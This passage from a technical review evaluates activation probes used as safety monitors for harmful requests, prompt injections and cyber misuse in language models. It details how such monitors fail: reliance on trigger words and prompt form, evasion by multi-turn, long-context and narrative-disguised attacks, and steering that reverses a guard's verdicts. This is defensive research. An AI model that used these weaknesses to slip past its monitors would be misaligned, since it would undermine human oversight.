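Sim and Park conclude that class means are more stable on the hardest benchmarks, which they defined in advance as BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. In this comparison, nearly all of that advantage comes from ToxicChat. Class means did worse than the other method on BeaverTails and practically tied with it on PKU-SafeRLHF.

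They also measured how far apart the harmful and harmless scores were, relative to their spread, before the final classifier combined the layers. On the hard benchmarks, optimised boundaries kept 31% of the separation they had in training, and class means kept 92%. These percentages overstate the difference, because a boundary fitted in thousands of dimensions can separate its own training prompts partly by chance and would have lost some separation on any new prompts. On the held-out benchmarks, the separation itself was 0.95 for class means and 0.85 for optimised boundaries.

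In a contrary result, *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that a method that classifies prompts by their distance from the two class means, corrected for how activations vary, averaged 76.0% accuracy on held-out datasets, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. It did much worse on instructions hidden in emails and other documents, but better on AdvBench and every harmless dataset. Class means may therefore work better on plain harmful requests, where the whole prompt has one purpose, than on attacks buried in harmless text. The mean difference is a sensible candidate for a cyberattacks probe that screens direct requests, although there is little evidence for preferring it.

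### Prompted probes and sparse-autoencoder probes

Another option is to change what the probe reads. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) compares ordinary last-token probes on a version of GPT-4o with two alternatives.

In prompted probing, the monitor adds a yes-or-no question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence. A linear probe then reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question encourages the model to gather relevant information at that point. An ordinary probe adds almost no computation, but prompted probing requires the monitored model to process the passage again in the new format.

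The sparse-autoencoder probe uses the autoencoder's features instead of the activation. It takes each feature's highest value over all tokens, keeps the 1,000 features whose averages differ most between the two classes, and fits a logistic regression to them.

Tillman and Mossing used passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. For each category, they tested transfer from English to other languages and between single messages and multi-turn conversations. Among probes with the same score on familiar data, prompted probes did as well as or better than ordinary probes on the shifted data in all four combinations of category and shift. Sparse-autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary probes in two. The test sets had only 149 positive examples for harassment and 222 for violence before they were split by language or format, so small differences may be noise.

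In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the sparse-autoencoder probe also lost more performance on new datasets in Llama than the probe on ordinary activations, with a pooled AUROC of 0.838 against 0.912. But in Gemma it had the higher accuracy, 76.2% against 68.3%. Interpretable features evidently don't always transfer to new datasets.

Some of the benefit of prompted probing may come from giving the model a few more tokens in which to process the request, rather than from the question itself. David and colleagues added a fixed, neutral suffix after the user's message, which did not mention the particular harm, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the end of the suffix. On held-out datasets, recall at 1% false positives rose from 38.9% to 47.2%.

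Unlike a neutral suffix, a question could name a new harm. A developer could train the probe on phishing with a question about phishing, then ask about denial of service at test time. Tillman and Mossing did not try this. They used the same categories in training and testing, and changed only the language or format.

### From a new dataset to a new subcategory

A probe's score on a held-out dataset can overstate or understate how well it would detect a held-out subcategory. The score can be too high because other datasets may contain the same harms. The probe did much better on AdvBench and HarmBench when only one of them was missing from training. The score can be too low because of false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text, such as the Enron emails and tool-use conversations. A probe could raise all of those false alarms and still recognise a new kind of attack in a familiar format.

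On BeaverTails, Bosco and Srinivasan's probe had an AUROC of 1.00 when one harm category was left out of training. When the whole dataset was left out, none of the five methods Sim and Park compared averaged more than 0.77. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, and the harmless prompts may too, but it adds to the suspicion that the perfect score depended on easily detected differences between harmful and harmless text.

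XSTest showed the opposite pattern. Probes trained on seven of its eight groups averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 on the eighth, whereas methods trained on six other benchmarks and no XSTest prompts averaged between 0.975 and 0.996. Training on a wide range of harms from elsewhere seems to have helped more than training on a few hundred prompts in XSTest's own style. This is encouraging for developers who can collect varied data, but it is weaker evidence about unseen subcategories, because the six large benchmarks probably cover most of the harms in XSTest, including the discrimination and privacy violations that were missing from training when those groups were held out.

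The recalls of 39% to 46% at a 1% false-positive rate on new datasets are the most relevant figures for the denial-of-service example. Those probes had trained on several varieties of most of the attacks they were tested on. A new kind of attack would probably also use new wording, and nothing in these experiments suggests that recall on it would be higher.

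## Controlled tests of whether probes read harm or surface wording

A probe may have low recall on new datasets for either of two reasons. It may respond to harm, but too weakly to reach the threshold when the prompts look unfamiliar. Or it may respond to surface wording, meaning the words and sentence forms that its harmful training prompts happened to share. A probe that relies on wording would miss new harms described in other words and flag harmless prompts about the harms in its training data. Scores on held-out datasets don't show which explanation is correct, because a new dataset changes both the wording and the harms. Researchers have therefore written test prompts that change either the wording or the harm and keep the other the same.

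### What each explanation predicts for denial of service

Phishing requests mention emails, passwords, links and login pages, while denial-of-service requests mention traffic, servers and bandwidth. The two kinds of request may still share general words such as "victim" or "untraceable", and they often share a form, such as an instruction to write something that secretly works against another person.

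Suppose the cyberattacks probe's training data contains many requests such as "Write an email that gets staff to enter their passwords on a fake login page without suspecting anything". The table shows how three simplified probes, each relying on a single cue, would treat new prompts.

| New prompt | Probe that detects harm | Probe that detects phishing words | Probe that detects the form |
|---|---|---|---|
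| "Write a script that takes a rival's website offline without anyone tracing it" | Flags | Misses | Flags |
| "How much traffic would make a rival's website unreachable on Saturday?" | Flags | Misses | Misses |
| "How do I teach staff to spot a fake login page?" | Passes | False alarm | Passes |
| "Write an invitation that gets Dana to her surprise party without suspecting anything" | Passes | Passes | False alarm |

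The prompt in the top row can't show whether a probe detects harm or form. The same problem affects any test on a held-out subcategory, since people who write a dataset tend to write all its subcategories in one style. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a test that failed for a similar reason. The test's developers wanted to distinguish unsafe help from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A linear probe solved the test with one family of topics held out, but so did a classifier that used only word counts, so the developers discarded the test.

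### Near-perfect probes that miss most harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues made the most detailed case that probes rely on surface wording. They studied seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes were support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from both classes, and used the final token's activation in the last layer.

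On new prompts from the training datasets, accuracy was above 98%. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions plus one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on three datasets the probes had not seen. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Harmful training data | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, Dolly (harmless) | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, AdvBench |
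|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTails | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

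Recall never exceeded 44% on any model. The form of the prompts may explain this better than a badly placed threshold. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe could separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca just by detecting questions, and it would then classify harmful instructions as harmless. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the low recall, because the Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of Dolly's harmless prompts but none of HarmBench's harmful ones.

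To test whether vocabulary alone was enough to classify the familiar data, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of single words and short word sequences. With single words and pairs, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) likewise reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for word counts on toxicity and jailbreak detection. For sentiment, word counts reached only 0.83 and a method that used activations reached 0.97, since phrases such as "not bad" depend on how words combine. Word counts can therefore separate the usual safety datasets, but this doesn't prove that probes do so the same way.

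### Harmless rewrites and paraphrases

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while preserving its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original test data, but between 8% and 37% accurate on the rewrites. Since every rewrite was harmless, the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them.

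GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their phrasing and structure but not their meaning, and most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the figures for probes that had Alpaca as their harmless training data:

| Model | Source of the prompts | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
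| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues call this cue "instructional patterns". They found a second cue, trigger words, by running the probes on XSTest's safe prompts, which use words such as "kill" in harmless contexts. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

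These results show that form alone can trigger a probe, but they don't show that harm has no effect. Wang and colleagues never paraphrased the harmful originals. If the probes still flagged those paraphrases, they would be responding to harm as well as form. Some of the rewrites were also odd, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb". A language model may process these rewrites partly as garbled versions of the harmful prompts.

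None of the harmless training prompts had AdvBench's form, so form predicted the label as well as harm did, and training did not favor a probe that detected harm over one that detected form. The failure therefore reflects these training sets more than what a probe could learn from the same activations.

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is inherent to probing, because it persisted across layers and classifiers. Logistic regression and a small neural network also had only 23% to 30% accuracy on the rewrites. Probes on the first layer, where activations reflect little more than individual words, reached 94% to 98% on familiar data. However, probes on the middle and last layers caught 8 to 18 percentage points more of AdvBench than first-layer probes did, so the deeper layers did add some information that transferred.

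When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But they used only prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where the safe and unsafe prompts differ in wording as well as harm. The test doesn't show how the models would have classified the harmless rewrites.

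### Training on prompts that defeat keywords

Tsatsos tested probes trained on XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts, making trigger words much less useful for telling them apart. On held-out groups, his probes clearly beat a text-only classifier that counted character sequences. Classifiers that counted whole words did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.68, and prompt length alone was no better than chance.

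He then applied the same classifiers to prompts from OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign.

| Classifier trained on XSTest | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
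| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Character sequences | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

The probes' lead over the text classifier was 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, and for Llama it was within the margin of error. With Alpaca's ordinary instructions as the harmless class, the same probes had an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998. A developer who tested only against Alpaca would not have noticed that the probes flag around a third of benign prompts that merely sound dangerous. (The labels come from OR-Bench's automated moderation, so some of the "benign" prompts may be debatable.)

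The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. A threshold set on XSTest missed most of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, although the default threshold caught 59% to 81% of them. Overfitting probably explains some of the misses. Tsatsos trained these probes on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights gives its own training prompts unusually confident scores. A threshold set on those scores will be too strict for new prompts from any source.

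He mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models that developers later trained from it. AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the stable AUROC again did not reflect a change in false alarms. On successors trained on another model's reasoning, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's benign prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

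Classifiers that work from text can also depend on explicit wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a language model that judges whether requests are safe. The researchers measured how its activations changed between less and more explicit phrasings of the same requests. Adding that change to the activations, without changing the text, reversed the guard's verdicts. A direction computed only from harmless prompts also had a strong effect. A monitor with this weakness could miss a denial-of-service request that politely asks how to make a competitor "unavailable".

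### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A stricter control also keeps the topic the same. *The Entanglement Wall* compares harmful requests with legitimate work on the same subject, such as deploying malware versus analysing it in an authorised investigation. On 70 such pairs, its mean-difference probes had an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.86. Text-only classifiers trained on the same data scored 0.98 or 0.99 on the broad test but only 0.54 and 0.57 on these pairs.

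In the same work, logistic-regression probes trained on just 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 66 to 68 of the 70 pairs. A classifier based on word counts did so in 41 pairs, and one based on counts of character sequences did so in 49. This is some of the best evidence that probes respond to more than surface wording, since their training data contained no matched pairs.

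Across all 140 prompts, though, the logistic probes' AUROC was only 0.80 to 0.89. A simple model shows why. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that both members of a pair share (topic and phrasing), a constant added for harm, and noise. If the shared part and the noise are normally distributed, the fraction of the variation within each class that comes from the shared part is

1 − (Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(R))²

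where R is the share of pairs ranked correctly and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For Llama, with an AUROC of 0.799 and R of 0.943, the fraction is 1 − (0.84/1.58)², or 72%. The five models range from 57% to 74%, and the estimates are rough because each depends on only two to four misordered pairs. On this model, the probes do detect harm, but most of the variation in their scores comes from what the request is about and how it is phrased.

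That variation makes it hard to set one threshold for all topics. With thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts, the logistic probes caught 43% to 67% of the harmful requests in the pairs and flagged 1% to 7% of the harmless ones. The mean-difference probes caught at least 94% but flagged most of the harmless requests too.

Those mean-difference probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 40% to 80% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The form of the prompts may explain the gap, since XSTest consists mostly of short questions and the mean-difference probes were trained to detect harm using AdvBench's instructions.

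### Evidence from translation, clustering and suffixes

Translation changes nearly all the words of a prompt but keeps its meaning. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* trained probes on the English XSTest prompts and tested them on machine translations. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.993 in French, 0.964 in Mandarin and 0.931 in Hindi, but 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. A probe that had learned only English trigger words could not have scored so high in Mandarin.

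However, the test prompts were translations of the training prompts. A probe could have learned the meanings of 450 particular requests and recognised them in another language without learning what makes a request harmful. The English result raises a similar concern, because AUROC was 0.997 when random splits left other prompts from the same XSTest group in training, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 when Tsatsos held out whole groups on his four base models.

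*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides activation space into regions without using labels. In two instruction-tuned models, 99% and 100% of harmful prompts fell into regions that contained no benign prompts. When prompts were clustered by word counts instead, only 27% of harmful prompts fell into clusters with no benign prompts. This suggests that the models' activations reflect more than vocabulary, but the comparison favours activations because word counts perform much better with a classifier trained on labelled prompts.

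David and Fomin (2026) respond to the trigger-word explanation in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They added a short instruction after the user's message, read the activation at the end of that instruction, and tested on datasets left out of training. An instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign raised mean AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma. An instruction to classify it as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, raised it by almost as much, 3.6 and 2.7 points. On Llama, adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean instead didn't help. The gains were small on a third model, Qwen.

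David and Fomin argue that the improvement can't come from trigger words, because "A" and "B" contain no attack vocabulary, but they don't claim that the probe detects harm itself. Their argument rules out trigger words in the added instruction. The user's message still contains trigger words, though, and the instruction could help the model combine them at the final token.

### Matched training data as a remedy

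Matched benign examples should help if probes learn surface cues because the training data makes those cues useful. In *The Entanglement Wall*, logistic-regression probes trained on matched pairs had an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, and 0.939 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. But word-count classifiers trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so the pairs still contained verbal cues. Each split also kept every category of request in the training data, so the experiment did not test whether probes detect unseen categories.

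In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested the remedy in a new setting, prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. They used six open models and AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. They first showed that the usual evaluation is too easy. A classifier given only the agent's position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

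They then added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data. "Clean twins" are the same moments in the same tasks without the injection, and "look-alikes" put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added attacks in plain text, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. They ran one test on different tasks in the same four applications, and another in which they trained on two applications and tested on the other two. The table gives the median share of cases flagged at the default threshold.

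| Test case | Same applications, standard training | Same applications, matched training | New applications, standard training | New applications, matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike (harmless) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Instruction to a human reader (harmless) | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

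The probe with matched training also raised fewer false alarms in new applications, but detection at the default threshold did not hold up there. Its scores were lower overall, so many attacks no longer reached the threshold, even though it separated plain-text attacks from their clean twins better, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78. The matched probes also used a different classifier, which explains part of the drop in false alarms. With standard training data, that classifier flagged 39% of clean twins and 89% of plain-text attacks in new applications.

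The remedy also worked best for the cues it targeted. Twins corrected only the reliance on position and look-alikes only the reliance on formatting, while using them together corrected both. All the training look-alikes used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the matched probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications and 21% in new ones.

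No published study appears to have trained a probe on matched data and tested it on a held-out subcategory of harm. Kale and Vishwanath held out applications, so the attacker's goals were new, but every attack was a prompt injection. Tsatsos trained on word-matched prompts, but most of the held-out groups are kinds of wording. Park, Jeong and colleagues' matched pairs for CatQA would allow a test on held-out parent categories, although those categories overlap.

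If harmful requests behave like prompt injections, matched phishing examples would prevent most false alarms about phishing awareness courses and some about load-testing one's own server. They might also lower the probe's scores for denial-of-service requests, and the developer would have no such requests to help decide how far to lower the threshold.

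## Evidence from probes built for cyber and weapons misuse in deployed models

Companies that run probes on their own models try to collect or generate examples of every kind of harm they can list, rather than rely on a probe to detect kinds missing from its training data. They often put a slower classifier behind the probe to catch its mistakes. Reflection AI and Google DeepMind have published detailed tests of this approach for cyber misuse. Neither reports leaving one kind of cyberattack out of training, but both report how their probes performed when the source or form of the data changed.

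### Covering a catalogue of attacks

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe monitors Beam, the company's language model, including during long tasks with software tools. To build the probe's training data, Alfano and colleagues chose techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that lists denial of service, and from HackTricks, an online handbook of hacking methods. They wrote objectives based on these techniques, took other objectives from two data vendors, and described a computer system for each objective. A language model playing the user then pursued the objective over many turns. If Beam refused, the model playing the user could rephrase the request or try another route from an earlier point in the conversation.

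A developer who did the same for the running example would generate denial-of-service requests, so that subcategory would no longer be held out. The only unseen attacks would be those missing from the catalogues or those the developer left out when choosing techniques.

Some of these techniques have natural matched benign examples. Alfano and colleagues count network scanning as harmful only when its purpose is malicious, so the data can include both harmful and benign scanning. They always count credential theft as harmful, so it has no such benign match.

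Labelling small parts of each conversation partly fills that gap. A language-model judge divided the conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions from the company's cyber policy. A refusal to steal credentials is therefore labelled harmless even though it mentions credentials. The training set has 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, and 22% of the chunks are harmful.

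Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with either one label per chunk or one per conversation. They measured partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve below a 10% false-positive rate and is rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On individual requests, the probes trained with chunk labels scored 0.89 to 0.90, and those trained with conversation labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. On whole conversations, the probes trained with conversation labels did slightly better, so a developer who tested only whole conversations would have picked the probes that were much worse at finding the harmful request.

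Even a harmful chunk contains many innocent words. Iris therefore uses a version of a training loss that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced for Anthropic's probes, which gives the highest-scoring tokens the most weight:

L = Σ_t α_t·ℓ(s_t, y), with α_t = exp(s_t/η) / Σ_u exp(s_u/η)

Here s_t is the score of token t before the sigmoid, y is the chunk's label, ℓ is the logistic loss and η is a constant called the temperature. Iris uses η = 0.1, so a token that scores 0.5 higher than another gets about 148 times as much weight. In a harmful chunk, training raises the scores of the few tokens that indicate harm and barely changes the scores of words such as "the".

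Iris is a nonlinear probe. A small network reduces each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, and a recurrent network then combines those 64 numbers with a running summary of the earlier tokens.

Google DeepMind used a much smaller dataset for its Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples, including 1,928 short attacks and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attacks. They also wrote or chose harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

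Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are trained on examples that language models generate from a written policy, which the company calls a constitution. The policy lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Developers can cover a new subcategory by adding it to the policy and generating more examples, but they have to identify the subcategory first.

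Testing can also miss a gap in the policy. Reflection AI used the same judge and policy to label its training and test data. If none of the policy's questions covers a new kind of attack, the judge will probably label it harmless in both, and the probe will be scored as correct when it doesn't flag the attack.

### Familiar techniques in an unfamiliar benchmark

Alfano and colleagues also tested Iris on Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. They used 1,000 harmful requests about ATT&CK techniques and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests, each a single message. They compared Iris with three language models that read the text and had the cyber policy in their instructions.

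The table shows the share of harmful requests each monitor flagged. The "1%" and "5%" thresholds were chosen to flag at most that share of harmless conversations in Reflection AI's validation data.

| Monitor | Own test data, 1% setting | CyberSecEval, 1% setting | Own test data, 5% setting | CyberSecEval, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 71.4% | 67.6% | 94.7% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 54.7% | 62.2% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
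| Kimi K3 | 40.9% | 57.6% | 84.9% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.6% | 52.7% | 81.3% | 74.8% |

Iris's recall was 16 points lower on CyberSecEval at the 5% setting. Iris had probably trained on most of the benchmark's techniques, since the benchmark and the training data both draw on ATT&CK, so the drop is weak evidence that Iris misses new kinds of attack.

Some of the drop also comes from the threshold. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 10.5% of harmless requests in its own test data but only 5.7% of those in CyberSecEval, so the same threshold was stricter on the benchmark. Partial AUROC avoids this difference, and it can be converted into the mean recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%:

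mean recall = 0.05 + 0.95 × (2 × partial AUROC − 1)

Iris's partial AUROC was 0.909 on its own test requests and 0.867 on CyberSecEval. These scores correspond to mean recalls of 83% and 75%, a drop of about 8 points.

The remaining drop does not seem to come from CyberSecEval being harder. All three language models had a higher partial AUROC on CyberSecEval than on Reflection AI's own requests. Kimi K3, for example, scored 0.877 on CyberSecEval and 0.849 on the requests. Iris was well ahead of the language models on its own data but slightly behind on the benchmark.

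Format is one possible explanation, because the median training conversation was 18,600 tokens long and CyberSecEval prompts are isolated requests. But Iris did well on short conversations from a source it had trained on. It caught 98.1% of harmful conversations from the vendor Handshake at the 5% setting, and these had about one request each. This test was slightly easier, since flagging either the request or the answer counted as a catch. The wording of CyberSecEval prompts may therefore matter more than their length. CyberSecEval may also define harmful requests differently from Reflection AI's policy, and some of its techniques may have been missing from training. Recall for each technique would help distinguish these explanations, but Alfano and colleagues don't report it.

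### Training on one source and testing on others

Results also varied among the sources that Iris had trained on:

| Source of test conversations | Harmful caught, 1% setting | Harmful caught, 5% setting | Harmless flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

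The synthetic campaign consists of the conversations Reflection AI generated with its automated attacker. More than half of the training conversations came from deployment, yet at the 1% setting Iris missed a larger share of harmful conversations in deployment data than in any other source. A shortage of training examples is therefore unlikely to explain the higher miss rate. Real use may be more varied than generated attacks, or its harmful requests may be less obvious.

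False alarm rates varied just as much. Iris flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another dataset. The Gray Swan rate is far higher, though imprecise, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

Alfano and colleagues then trained probes only on the synthetic campaign and compared them with probes trained on a mixture of all the sources. Each training set had between 316,000 and 326,000 chunks. The table shows the probes' mean recall, calculated from their partial AUROCs with the formula above.

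| Probe | Campaign test, campaign training | Campaign test, mixed training | Other sources, campaign training | Other sources, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 88% | 87% | 43% | 69% |
| Small neural network on single tokens | 82% | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| Attention | 72% | 65% | 29% | 45% |

Reflection AI came closest to testing Iris on unseen harms when it trained Iris on the campaign alone and tested it on other sources. Mean recall on those sources was only 43%, even though the campaign drew on two catalogues of attacks. Adding the other sources to the training data raised this to 69% and lowered recall on the campaign by about one point. Since recall was only 69% even with this mixed training, the other sources are also harder to classify. As with held-out datasets, new kinds of attack are only one possible reason for the lower recall.

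Other experiments varied one part of the campaign at a time: which model generated the conversations, whether the tools were simulated or real, and whether the requests were direct or adversarial. Training on one condition and testing on the other changed partial AUROC by at most 0.012 in five of the six directions and lowered it by 0.029 in the sixth. Leaving out the deployment and vendor data lowered Iris's score on those sources by 0.138.

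The probe therefore worked well on new tactics and tools within the campaign. The bigger loss must come from something that varies more between sources than within the campaign. One possible cause is a difference in users' goals, which would include unfamiliar subcategories. Another is writing style, because a language model wrote every user message in the campaign, including the direct requests.

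Adding training data kept helping up to the full million chunks, with no clear plateau. Extra labels gave almost no such gain on held-out categories of XSTest, but Alfano and colleagues tested on the same sources they trained on. Each larger training set also added whole conversations, which probably brought in new goals as well as more examples of old ones. In the worked model, only the new goals would help with an unseen subcategory, and the scaling results do not separate their effect from that of the extra examples.

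A high average detection rate can also hide particular behaviours that the probe fails to detect. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts, Iris flagged 93% of them at the 5% setting. Before monitoring, 77 of the behaviours had at least one successful attack. With Iris, 16 still had at least one that was not flagged, and an attacker needs only one. Shade received no feedback from Iris, so it could not search for weaknesses in the probe.

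### How changes of form affected the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on forms of attack that were rare or missing in training. The table gives the share of attacks of each form that each monitor missed, and the share of harmless multi-turn cybersecurity conversations it flagged.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative disguises missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged |
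|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 8% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 14% | 75% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 11% |
| Attention probe also trained on long contexts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 3% | 36% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 20% |

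The long-context attacks hide a harmful request in a very large amount of code. Averaging over all the tokens diluted the signal from the request, and the ordinary attention probe had a similar problem. The rolling attention probe computes attention-weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest one. It fixed most of the problem without long training examples. Training directly on long contexts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

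The second row of the table looks excellent until the last column. Taking the highest moving average caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. (The linear probes may also have suffered from poor training settings. On other datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, against 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work.)

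The jailbreak results are less encouraging for new subjects than they appear. Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreaks by applying known disguises to the short attacks, and the rolling attention probe missed 9% of the plain versions but only 2% of the disguised ones. The disguise evidently made some requests easier to detect. The probe may have reacted to the disguise itself, or the extra text may have given it more chances to reach its threshold. Either effect could help the probe catch a disguised denial-of-service request but not a plain one. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would show how much of the score comes from the disguise.

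Better architecture helped less with multi-turn attacks and narrative disguises, in which a story conceals the request. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. An architecture that can pick out the ten highest-scoring tokens in a million helps only if the probe gives high scores to the harmful tokens.

They also trained each probe architecture from 100 random starting points and chose the version with the lowest validation error. The version that did best on the shifted test data often had much lower test error than the chosen one. For the most affected architecture, weighted test error was 0.045 for the chosen version and 0.022 for the best. So two probes with the same design and training data can generalise quite differently, and validation data without the shift doesn't reliably identify the better one.

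### A reviewer behind the probe

A developer can make a probe more sensitive without blocking more harmless requests if a second system checks what the probe flags. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others therefore use or propose a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute scores all traffic and passes selected conversations to a language model, which makes the final decision from the text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of safety research, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe.

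In the first work on Anthropic's probes, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the probes worked well as a first stage of monitoring. They also retrained only the monitored model's final layer as a detector. This stronger way of reusing the model's computation outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues send flagged conversations to a second stage instead of refusing them immediately. This lets the first stage flag much more traffic, so even a weak classifier can be sensitive enough to be useful. This design, together with newer models and other optimisations, matched the robustness of their earlier single large classifier while adding 5.4 times less computation. They then used linear probes to reduce computation further.

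A cascade should also help with unseen subcategories, as the invented scores from the running example illustrate. If the probe sends 10% of harmless requests to a reviewer, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of those, the total false-positive rate is 0.1%. Suppose the reviewer also recognises 90% of the harmful requests it receives.

| Harmful requests | Recall, probe alone at 0.1% false positives | Recall, probe and reviewer at 0.1% false positives |
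|---|---|---|
| Phishing, malware, credential theft | 82% | 90% |
| Denial of service | 14% | 69% |
| A harm the probe cannot distinguish from harmless text | 0.1% | 9% |

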